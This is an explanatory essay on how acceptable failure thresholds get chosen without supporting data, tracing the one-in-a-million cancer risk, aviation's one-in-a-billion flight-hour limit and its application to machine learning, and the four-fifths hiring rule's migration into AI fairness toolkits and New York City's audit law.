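# How tolerable failure rates for AI systems are chosen when there are no data to set them

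## What a tolerable failure rate is and where the number can come from

A tolerable failure rate is the highest failure rate at which someone with authority, such as a regulator, a standards body or the company that built the system, will allow people to use it. For a car brake or a light bulb, engineers can often take the figure from long records of use. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems seldom have such records, because many are new, their developers keep changing them, and some of the most feared failures are rare or haven't happened yet. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, so people set limits before anyone can show that they are the right ones.

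### The basic terms

A failure rate measures how often a system fails or misbehaves per stated unit, such as an hour of operation or a person screened. The tolerable failure rate is the highest rate that people decide to accept. According to Open University teaching material, scientists do the measuring, and society as a whole determines what is tolerable on social, political, cultural and economic grounds. In practice, a very small group can choose the figure, as happened with a famous cancer limit discussed later.

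Risk tolerance, a broader idea, is how much expected harm (likelihood combined with severity) an organisation or a society will accept. A company might accept a chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong once in 50 answers, yet refuse to release one that recommends a dangerous drug dose once in 50,000. Its risk tolerance could be the same in both cases, but the tolerable failure rate differs because the harm per failure does.

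An acceptance criterion is the written test that a system must pass before release or approval. It may include a number ("no more than three dangerous doses in 10,000 test questions") or not ("the review board must find the risks acceptable"). Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Suppose a chatbot produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 queries and a filter stops 99 of every 100 such answers. One dangerous answer then gets through per 100,000 queries. The residual risk is that rate combined with the harm each one does.

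At a rate of one dangerous answer per 100,000 queries, the risk to each user grows with use. Someone who sends this chatbot ten queries a day sends 3,650 a year, and the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in that time is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,650, or about 3.6%. That is about 1 in 28 per user per year. If a million people use the chatbot this way, it gives about 36,500 dangerous answers a year, or 100 a day. The rates per query, per user per year and per day all describe the same system, so a limit that leaves out the denominator could mean any of them.

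Systems that sort people into two groups, such as medical tests, need a further distinction because they can go wrong in two directions. Take an invented test for a disease that 50 people in 1,000 have:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Test negative | 5 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 860 |
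| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A false positive is a healthy person with a positive result, and a false negative is an ill person with a negative one. The rate of false positives depends on the denominator, since they are one in ten of the healthy people but more than two thirds of the people with a positive result (95 of 140). The overall failure rate is 100 in 1,000. A useless test that called everybody healthy would have an overall rate of only 50 in 1,000, which is why such tests usually have separate limits for sensitivity and specificity.

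### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs a system n times and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate per trial is p, the chance of one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how many clean trials it takes to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p, which is called the zero-failure bound. For p = 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 trials, and 3/p gives 3,000.

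The 95% describes the test, in that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. After one failure, the developer needs roughly 4,700 trials in all, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

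Showing directly that a failure rate is very small takes an impractical number of tests. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, Mantel and Bryan (1961) calculated the numbers for cancer tests on mice, at 99% confidence. If none of a hundred mice develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%. Showing directly that the risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. Mantel and Bryan added that enormous studies may be self-defeating, because a few of so many animals will develop unusual illnesses anyway, and nobody could rule out the chemical as the cause.

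The derivation also multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, so it assumes that p stays constant. If a developer finds a failure at trial 2,000, repairs the system and then runs 1,000 clean trials, only those 1,000 count towards the repaired version, and they support a limit of about 1 in 333. The mix of requests can also differ between testing and real use. A certain kind of request might make up 3 of the 3,000 test trials but a tenth of real use. Three clean trials cannot rule out a 63% failure rate on those requests, so the system could fail in 6% of real use even though it passed every trial. The failure rate can change too as users learn and some look for weak spots. Mantel and Bryan had a similar worry about laboratory tests on inbred mice, which resemble one another far more closely than the people the results are meant to protect.

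### Five places a number can come from

When the data that would justify a limit are missing, the number has to come from somewhere else.

- It can come from a comparator, the existing practice (usually human performance) against which people judge the new system, much as Starr proposed in 1969, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, to compare industrial risks with the risks of other activities.
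- It can be a convention borrowed from another field, where it may have had good reasons that do not travel with it.
- It can follow from what the test can detect: a developer who can afford 3,000 trials has no way to demonstrate anything stricter than 1 in 1,000, and may therefore make that the limit.
- It can follow from what the system already achieves, with the line drawn just above the current failure rate so that the system passes.
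- Or it can come out of bargaining, when parties who want different figures settle on one that all of them can live with.

A real limit often has more than one of these behind it.

### How one in a million hardened

A placeholder number is one that people adopt provisionally, for convenience or as an example, without evidence that it is right. It hardens as people come to treat it as a requirement. The "one in a million" lifetime risk of cancer, a familiar threshold in US regulation between risks worth controlling and risks too small to matter, hardened over about three decades.

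In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, under which no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In the 1960s Congress made an exception for drugs given to livestock, such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. A carcinogenic drug could stay in use if "no residue" of it turned up in the meat. But a chemical test can only show that any residue is below the smallest amount it can detect. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, a memoir of his time as a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalls that this detection limit served as the safety standard in practice. A potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to detect. The FDA also used detection limits for aflatoxin, a poison from mould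 that contaminates peanuts. By 1972 chemists could detect a tenth of the amount that the agency allowed, but lowering the limit to match would have condemned a large part of the crop.

Mantel and Bryan, of the National Cancer Institute, had already published a solution. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces their work to a scare in 1959, when residues of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving. The health secretary wanted to know which levels of such substances were safe. Mantel and Bryan argued that nobody can demonstrate absolute safety, so one must first name a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety". They suggested 1 in 100 million "for example" and called the number arbitrary.

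Mantel and Bryan then used the figure as the target of a calculation. If 100 mice on some dose develop no tumours, the true risk at that dose may still be 4.5%. They assumed that risk falls more slowly with dose than experiments usually show, and worked out how far the dose must fall to bring 4.5% down to 1 in 100 million. The answer was 1/8,300 of the dose tested. With 1,000 mice and no tumours it was 1/1,000, so a company that tested more mice could sell at a higher dose. The same method would work with a different target. The paper *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs* adopted the idea of virtual safety but opposed any fixed level, arguing that 1 in 100 might be acceptable for a cancer drug while a decorative cosmetic might need something stricter than 1 in 100 million.

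In 1973 the FDA proposed to define "no residue" by Mantel and Bryan's method. Its notice in the Federal Register (1973), the US government's official journal, still gave 1 in 100 million only as an example, and described the resulting exposure level as "arbitrary but conservative". The agency also allowed the rate to be adjusted for how often consumers would be exposed. The animal tests assumed a dose every day for life, but a drug for a disease that affects at most 10% of animals would reach a consumer only some of the time. For such a drug, the calculation could use 1 in 10 million, because a tenth of that is 1 in 100 million.

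The final rule, in February 1977, set the maximum at 1 in 1 million, a hundred times laxer. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes, quotes the FDA's reasons. The agency considered the new level to be "of insignificant public health concern" and compared it with the yearly risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000. (The FDA's level is a lifetime risk, and the motor accident risk over a life of 70 years is about 1 in 58.) When the FDA proposed the rule again in 1979, it explained that many comments had called 1 in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and that it had itself found that figure "unduly limiting" without much gain to public health. The level should not significantly increase human cancer risk but should otherwise be "as high as possible" so that farmers and food makers could keep using the products. Outside suggestions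 had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency admitted that it was difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and said it chose the more cautious figure.

That is a reasoned choice, but it reads much more like bargaining between round numbers than an inference from data. Rodricks, who took part in the discussions, calls it a policy choice rather than a scientific one and credits the proposal to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer. His recollection differs from the notices in that it pairs Hutt's figure with a linear model, in which risk falls in proportion to dose, while the 1977 rule used it in Mantel and Bryan's calculation. The difference matters because Rodricks also reports that rival models fitted the animal data equally well but gave very different risks at low doses, so the same "1 in 1 million" could permit very different amounts of a drug.

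The FDA finished the rule in 1987, by which time it used linear extrapolation. *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, another set of notes, quotes the agency's finding of a "clear consensus" that risks of around 1 in 1 million were insignificant, with less agreement about higher risks. The FDA later explained that a detectable residue may now legally count as "no residue" if it is below the level corresponding to this risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives the figure as a lifetime risk "to the test animal", and eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* shows that this part of the code was still in force in August 2026.

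By then the number had spread beyond cattle drugs. Kelly, of the firm Delta Toxicology, found it in use for hazardous waste sites, pesticides and incinerators, and telephoned government agencies, campaign groups and former officials to ask where it came from. None of them could produce a document showing its origin. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that the phrase sounded nice. By her account, Mantel himself said of the original 1 in 100 million, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Her main complaint is that the FDA had meant 1 in 1 million as a risk too low to bother with, but others made it the highest risk they would accept.

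Kelly was arguing that clean-up rules cost too much, and she overstated parts of her case. The FDA's notices of 1977 and 1979 do give reasons, even if no official she phoned knew of them. She counts only two public comments on the proposed rules, but the FDA reported "many comments". By her own account, the hardening was also uneven. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1990 plan for waste sites made 1 in 1 million a "point of departure" within a range that extended to 1 in 10,000, though many clean-up guidelines still required the stricter end. Pesticide law went further. Turner (2011), a lawyer, reads the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 as allowing no more than a one-in-a-million cancer risk from residues in food. Kelly's central point still holds without the remark about the hat, because Mantel and Bryan had called their figure arbitrary in print.

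### Four questions

Four questions help to reconstruct a history like this one, and they apply to limits on AI systems just as well.

1. Where did the number first appear? The setting matters as much as the date, since an example in a statistics paper carries less weight than a clause in a regulation.
2. What reason did people give for it at the time? Reasons supplied years afterwards may be better ones, but they cannot explain the choice.
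3. Who adopted it, and did they keep the same denominator and the same purpose?
4. Did later evidence change it?

The cancer figure of 1 in 1 million would be hard to test against later evidence. By Kelly's figures, about one American in three develops cancer at some point, so if a million people each ran an extra risk of 1 in 1 million, researchers would have to detect one additional case among some 333,000. Researchers could instead study how regulators behaved. Travis (1987), in *Cancer Risk Management*, examined 132 federal decisions on carcinogens. Kelly concludes from that review that the risk agencies accepted in practice was closer to 1 in 10,000, the figure that the FDA had considered and rejected.

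## Aircraft systems: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

In both the United States and Europe, rule 25.1309 on airliner equipment and systems requires any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The rule does not give a number, but regulators' guidance defines the phrase as an average probability of about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The figure is older than modern AI, but aviation engineers now have to decide how to apply it to components that learn from data.

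The guidance sorts failure conditions (the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it) by severity, and the most severe must be the rarest.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10^-3 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10^-5 | C |
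| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10^-7 | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 | A |

### From one in a million to one in a billion

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded today's European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), set out the arithmetic in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*:

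1. Past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
2. About a tenth of these accidents came from problems with aircraft systems, which gives 10^-7.
3. New designs should do no worse, so 10^-7 becomes the limit for all system failures together.
4. An aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions. If they share the allowance equally, each gets 10^-9.

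Only the first two steps rest on accident data, and both are heavily rounded. The third is a policy choice, and the fourth is a guess. The JAA itself wrote that it assumed the hundred conditions "arbitrarily".

Sources give different figures even for the accident rate used as the starting point. The trade magazine Vertical, in *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, puts the rate in the 1970s at about four accidents per million hours. By that figure, a limit of 10^-7 required a fourfold improvement, whereas by the JAA's figure it only kept the rate from rising. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a life of 100 years lasts about 876,000 hours, which is close to one death per million hours. Neither the JAA nor its US counterpart mentions this comparison when explaining the choice, so it looks like a justification found afterwards.

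A historical appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes where the guess of 100 came from. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the supersonic airliner Concorde set a limit of 10^-7 for all catastrophic system failures combined, but no limit for any single failure condition. Nobody could check the combined limit until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft, which the regulators found onerous. When they carried the Concorde standard over into the general British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, they assumed at most 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9. A team designing landing gear could then check its own work without waiting for the team designing the autopilot.

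Because the limit applies to each failure condition separately, the total risk grows with the number of conditions. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in all. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times in the life of the fleet, which fits the FAA's description of "extremely improbable" as something not anticipated to happen to any aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause nine crashes, and a more complicated design with a thousand would be expected to have 90, even though each condition met the limit.

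The FAA adopted the British figures in its first circular on the subject, in 1982, aligned them with the European ones later that decade, and kept them when it rewrote the guidance in August 2024. In some ways the number is less rigid than the one-in-a-million cancer risk. The FAA doesn't treat it as a goal for accident rates, and may accept a calculated value up to three times higher as still "on the order of" 10^-9. A calculation that meets the number isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Under a separate, older principle, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

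### Three billion hours without a failure

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, according to the zero-failure bound. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years to log that many hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

For hardware, engineers estimate such low rates by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the main unit fails after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the main unit fails at a rate of 10^-6 per hour and the probability that the backup has already failed is 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe rate is 10^-9 per hour. A manufacturer can test the main unit's failure rate directly, since 300 units running for 10,000 hours each supply the necessary 3 million hours in a little over a year. The multiplication is valid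 only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA warns that they may not be. A fire or a maintenance error can disable both units at once.

Software is hard to treat this way. It fails when it runs into a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. A backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment. The JAA excluded software from its numerical method because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing, or what kind they are.

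Two papers from 1993 made the difficulty precise. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of the US space agency NASA examined the possible ways around it. Testing the finished program as a whole takes far too long, for the reason just given. Another method is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix errors, and to extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli showed that this also takes an impractical amount of testing to support a claimed failure rate near 10^-9 per hour.

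That left the idea of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions failed independently, each about once in 30,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be about 10^-9. But separate teams make related mistakes, often because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson had earlier run 27 independently written versions of one program through a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing by testing that the versions of a flight program fail together at a rate below 10^-9 per hour would take as much testing as showing that rate for a single program. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers who assume independence are assuming what they need to show.

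Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a rational observer should believe after a long run of successes. If the observer starts with no useful information about the failure rate, and the program has run for t hours without failing, then the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion. After a single failure-free year (8,760 hours), the chance of getting through the next billion hours is about 1 in 114,000.

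An observer may also know, for instance, that the programmers were careful and that their earlier products worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence but thought it too weak to close so large a gap. An observer could be confident of 10^-9 after a test of feasible length only if they were nearly confident before it began. Neither paper shows that flight software is unreliable. A program might well meet the limit, or contain no errors at all, even if no one could demonstrate this in advance by testing.

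### Process in place of a measured rate

Regulators responded by prescribing how developers must produce the software. Each program receives a development assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. The main standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for each level. Developers must write down requirements, trace every piece of code back to one of them, and review and test the results. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself, and people independent of the developers must check much of the work.

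A software level does not specify a failure rate, unlike the safety integrity levels used in other industries. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) notes that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and that engineers have applied numerical targets only to hardware. So when a manufacturer calculates 10^-9 for a computer-controlled system, the figure covers the computers and sensors, while confidence in the program comes from the way people wrote it. It seems reasonable that more careful work leaves fewer errors, but nobody has measured how many hours between failures level A achieves.

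### What the service record can and can't show

The sociologist John Downer has criticised such numbers at length, notably in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that tests and models always depend on judgements about which conditions matter and how closely a test resembles real flight. When the required failure rate is one in a billion flight hours, small errors in those judgements are enough to invalidate the result, so he concludes that no certification process can show that an aircraft meets it. Yet Downer accepts that modern airliners are extraordinarily reliable. He thinks this is because manufacturers change designs slowly and build on earlier aircraft that have flown for millions of hours, while investigators study each accident closely and engineers correct what they find. In his view, what engineers know about reliability comes mostly from aircraft in service, although the calculations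 are given the credit.

The FAA defends the Concorde values on fairly similar grounds. It says it has kept them because service experience shows that the safety achieved with them "continues to be acceptable". It credits that safety to the whole approach, including fail-safe design and engineering judgement, and not to the numbers alone.

That is a good argument for the package but a weak one for 10^-9 in particular. If the invented fleet above flew all its 90 million hours without a certain failure, the zero-failure bound would support a limit of about one failure in 30 million hours, which is still some thirty times higher than 10^-9. The JAA wrote that, for failures that could destroy an aircraft on their own, service experience without one "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". A good record is also weak evidence about a new part.

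The Boeing 737 MAX had such a part, a program that pushed the nose down when a sensor reading showed too steep an angle. A faulty reading from one sensor could trigger it, and did so in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly counter it, so the strictest limit never applied. The guidance makes this kind of mistake possible, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors and lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to demand clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. The 2024 revision does so but keeps the 10^-9 limit.

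### Machine learning

Machine learning undermines the process that replaced measurement. A programmer can point to the line of code that fulfils a requirement, but a neural network consists of millions of numbers set during training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, identifies this as the gap in current certification. SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies behind the slides, are jointly writing guidelines for such components, and their draft therefore shifts much of the attention to the training data and the learning process.

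The draft also covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards, and developers can't use it for anything above level C. Level C normally goes with failures that are major at worst, for which the limit is about 10^-5 per hour. Demonstrating that takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units could accumulate in about four months. The standards bodies say the restriction guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also happens to limit machine learning to uses where testing can still provide useful evidence about failure rates.

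Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for these components in addition to assurance levels. A model that no longer changes always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are not random in themselves. But the inputs vary, so one can define its failure probability as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Because the pilots are also looking out, its failure counts as minor, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour. The safety analysis translates this into a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available. Suppose, for illustration, that the system must recognise the sign in at least six of them. If errors in different images were independent, the system would miss only about 1.6 signs in 10,000 even if the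 network missed the sign in 12% of images. But the images come from the same camera within seconds of one another, so whatever hides the sign in one may hide it in all 12. If it always does, the system misses 12% of signs, 600 times the limit. The case for voting programs failed in 1993 because it relied on the same assumption of independence, though the target there was far stricter.

All of this could change before ED-324 is published. The standards bodies received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on AI, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

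EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's general law on AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it will not allow systems to keep learning in operation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, connecting these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation, was due in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had neither published it nor answered the comments on the first, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also favours a gradual approach, starting with low-risk uses, and separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning.

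EASA (2026) said in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which leaves the old limits in place. Meanwhile, its technical work is moving beyond what the draft standard covers. In June 2026 the agency requested comments on a paper about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and about operations where EASA expects that the human user may not be present.

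## Hiring tests: the four-fifths rule

When an employer uses a test to choose among applicants, some groups usually pass more often than others. The four-fifths rule is a rough American guide to when the gap is large enough to look into. In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies wrote that they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it was below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate. Developers of AI hiring tools later used 80% as a pass mark.

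Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of an employer who selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 74%, which is evidence of adverse impact under the rule. If the employer had selected 72% of the Black applicants, the ratio would have been exactly 80% and the employer would have passed.

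The rule sets a tolerance for disparity, not for error. The ratio doesn't depend on whether the people selected can do the job. An employer who chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 100% with enough applicants, while a test that predicted job performance very well might have a ratio of 60%.

Adverse impact is also not illegal in itself. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma and an intelligence test. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a requirement that screens out more Black applicants, even unintentionally, unless the requirement is related to the job. Lawyers call this kind of effect disparate impact. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact has to justify the test, usually with a validation study showing that it predicts or represents performance on the job. Such studies are expensive, and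 employers with ratios above 80% can usually avoid them.

### A compromise between 70% and 90%

The four-fifths figure came from California. According to Thomas's *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals, the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, in 1971 and published guidelines containing the rule in October 1972.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, looked for an official explanation of why the committee chose 80% and found none. They found only an anecdotal account of the committee's meeting, which describes two compromises. Some members wanted a proper statistical test as the first step, but the commission's staff, who had to enforce the guidelines, couldn't realistically carry one out. The committee therefore put a simple ratio first and kept the statistics for cases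 that failed it. The second compromise was over the ratio itself. One camp wanted 70% and another wanted 90%, so the committee settled on 80%. The account gives no reason for 70% or 90%, so the number seems to have come purely from bargaining.

The case for having a simple ratio at all was much stronger. By 1974 the federal office that supervised government contractors was using the rule to decide which employers to examine further. When the four agencies adopted it in 1978, Watkins and Chen report, the EEOC's chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year, and her staff needed some way to pick out the worst cases. Anyone with a list of applicants can calculate the ratio, so an employer can check its own ratio before an investigator calls. In their official answers to questions about the Guidelines, the agencies called 80% a "rule of thumb" and said they did not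 intend it as a legal definition.

With a simple threshold, employers also knew when the government would leave them alone. Blumrosen, who had advised the EEOC on the Guidelines, expected this to encourage employers to hire more women and minorities (*The Bottom Line Concept in Equal Employment Opportunity Law*, 1980). The agencies normally looked only at the result of the whole hiring process. Suppose a résumé screener advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 70%, and interviewers then hire 20% of the remaining men and 26% of the remaining women. Overall, the employer hires 10% of the men and 9.1% of the women, a ratio of 91%, so the agencies would usually not have examined the screener. A woman rejected by the screener could still sue, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court confirmed that a good overall result is no defence against such a claim.

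### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 67%. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the adverse impact under the rule would have been on men instead.

The table adds a third, larger firm. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if every applicant had the same 25% chance of being hired.

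| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 67% | about 4 in 5 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 67% | about 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 67% | less than 1 in a million |

Statisticians commonly call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1 time in 20, so even the difference at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex would not qualify. If a firm of that size treated everyone identically and hired a quarter of applicants on average, one sex's hiring rate would still fall below 80% of the other's more than a third of the time.

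The rule can also miss real disparities. Thomas imagines an employer who promotes all 5,000 people in one group and 4,000 of the 5,000 in another. The ratio is exactly 80%, so the employer passes the test, even though chance could not plausibly explain why all 1,000 people who missed out belong to the same group.

The agencies knew about both problems. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. An unusual applicant pool can also excuse a low ratio, for instance after a recruitment drive aimed at women.

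Courts have given the figure even less weight. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for them, and federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test on hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers had tested positive, against about 0.3% of white officers. The ratio of the pass rates was about 99%, far above the 80% threshold, but Black officers failed more than four times as often, and the difference was statistically significant. The court held that this was enough to require the city to defend the test.

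Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants they detect differences that hardly matter. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is less than 1 in 100,000, yet the women's selection rate is 98% of the men's. This is a good reason to consider the size of a gap as well as its significance, but it isn't a reason to set the threshold at 80% rather than 75% or 85%.

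### How it became a pass mark in software

Computer scientists needed a definition of discrimination that a program could calculate. Watkins and Chen trace the usual one to a paper by Feldman and colleagues, who wrote that a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if

P(selected | minority group) / P(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

This resembles the four-fifths rule but leaves out its exceptions and everything that follows the first calculation in a legal case. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the test is related to the job, and applicants can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. Watkins and Chen call the borrowing "epistemic trespassing", which is when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence.

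A ratio of exactly 0.8, as in Thomas's example, counts as disparate impact under the formula but not under the Guidelines. The formula also always divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the agencies divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of the majority group and 80% of the minority, the agencies' ratio is 62.5% and the formula's is 160%, so the formula does not count this as disparate impact.

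More seriously, the meaning of a good score changed. If an employer scored above 80%, the agencies would probably investigate others first, but they had not declared its test fair. Programmers then built the ratio into fairness toolkits, software packages for checking models for bias. A demonstration of one of the best known, IBM's AI Fairness 360, treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The ratio also spread to areas where the law never used it. Watkins and Chen point out that the main US fair lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule, although a bank's programmers can apply the same function to loans.

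Raghavan and Kim are particularly concerned about developers who use the ratio as a target while building a model. Courts use statistics to examine decisions an employer has already made, whereas a developer can keep adjusting a model until it meets the target, and some adjustments make it worse at selecting candidates. The developer of the résumé screener described earlier could raise the women's rate from 35% to 40% by advancing extra women almost at random. The ratio would reach 80%, but the tool would be no better at recognising good female candidates. The ratio might also change once an employer uses the tool, because the employer's applicants may differ from the people in the developer's data.

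Raghavan and Kim want developers to keep comparing selection rates. They argue that developers and auditors have information during development that a court will lack later, and that regulators should push them to use it in a combination of tests. That seems right for individual measures. For example, a developer can check whether a model predicts job performance equally well for men and women, which cannot be determined from a ratio of selection rates.

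### New York City requires the ratio but no pass mark

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

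The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

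In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 80%. Perhaps most tools do produce ratios that high, but employers with lower ratios also had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't cover their tools. If some did so, 80% works as an informal pass mark, although the law doesn't set one.

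The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

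### Federal agencies abandon the Guidelines

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as possible. The EEOC later decided to stop investigating them, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

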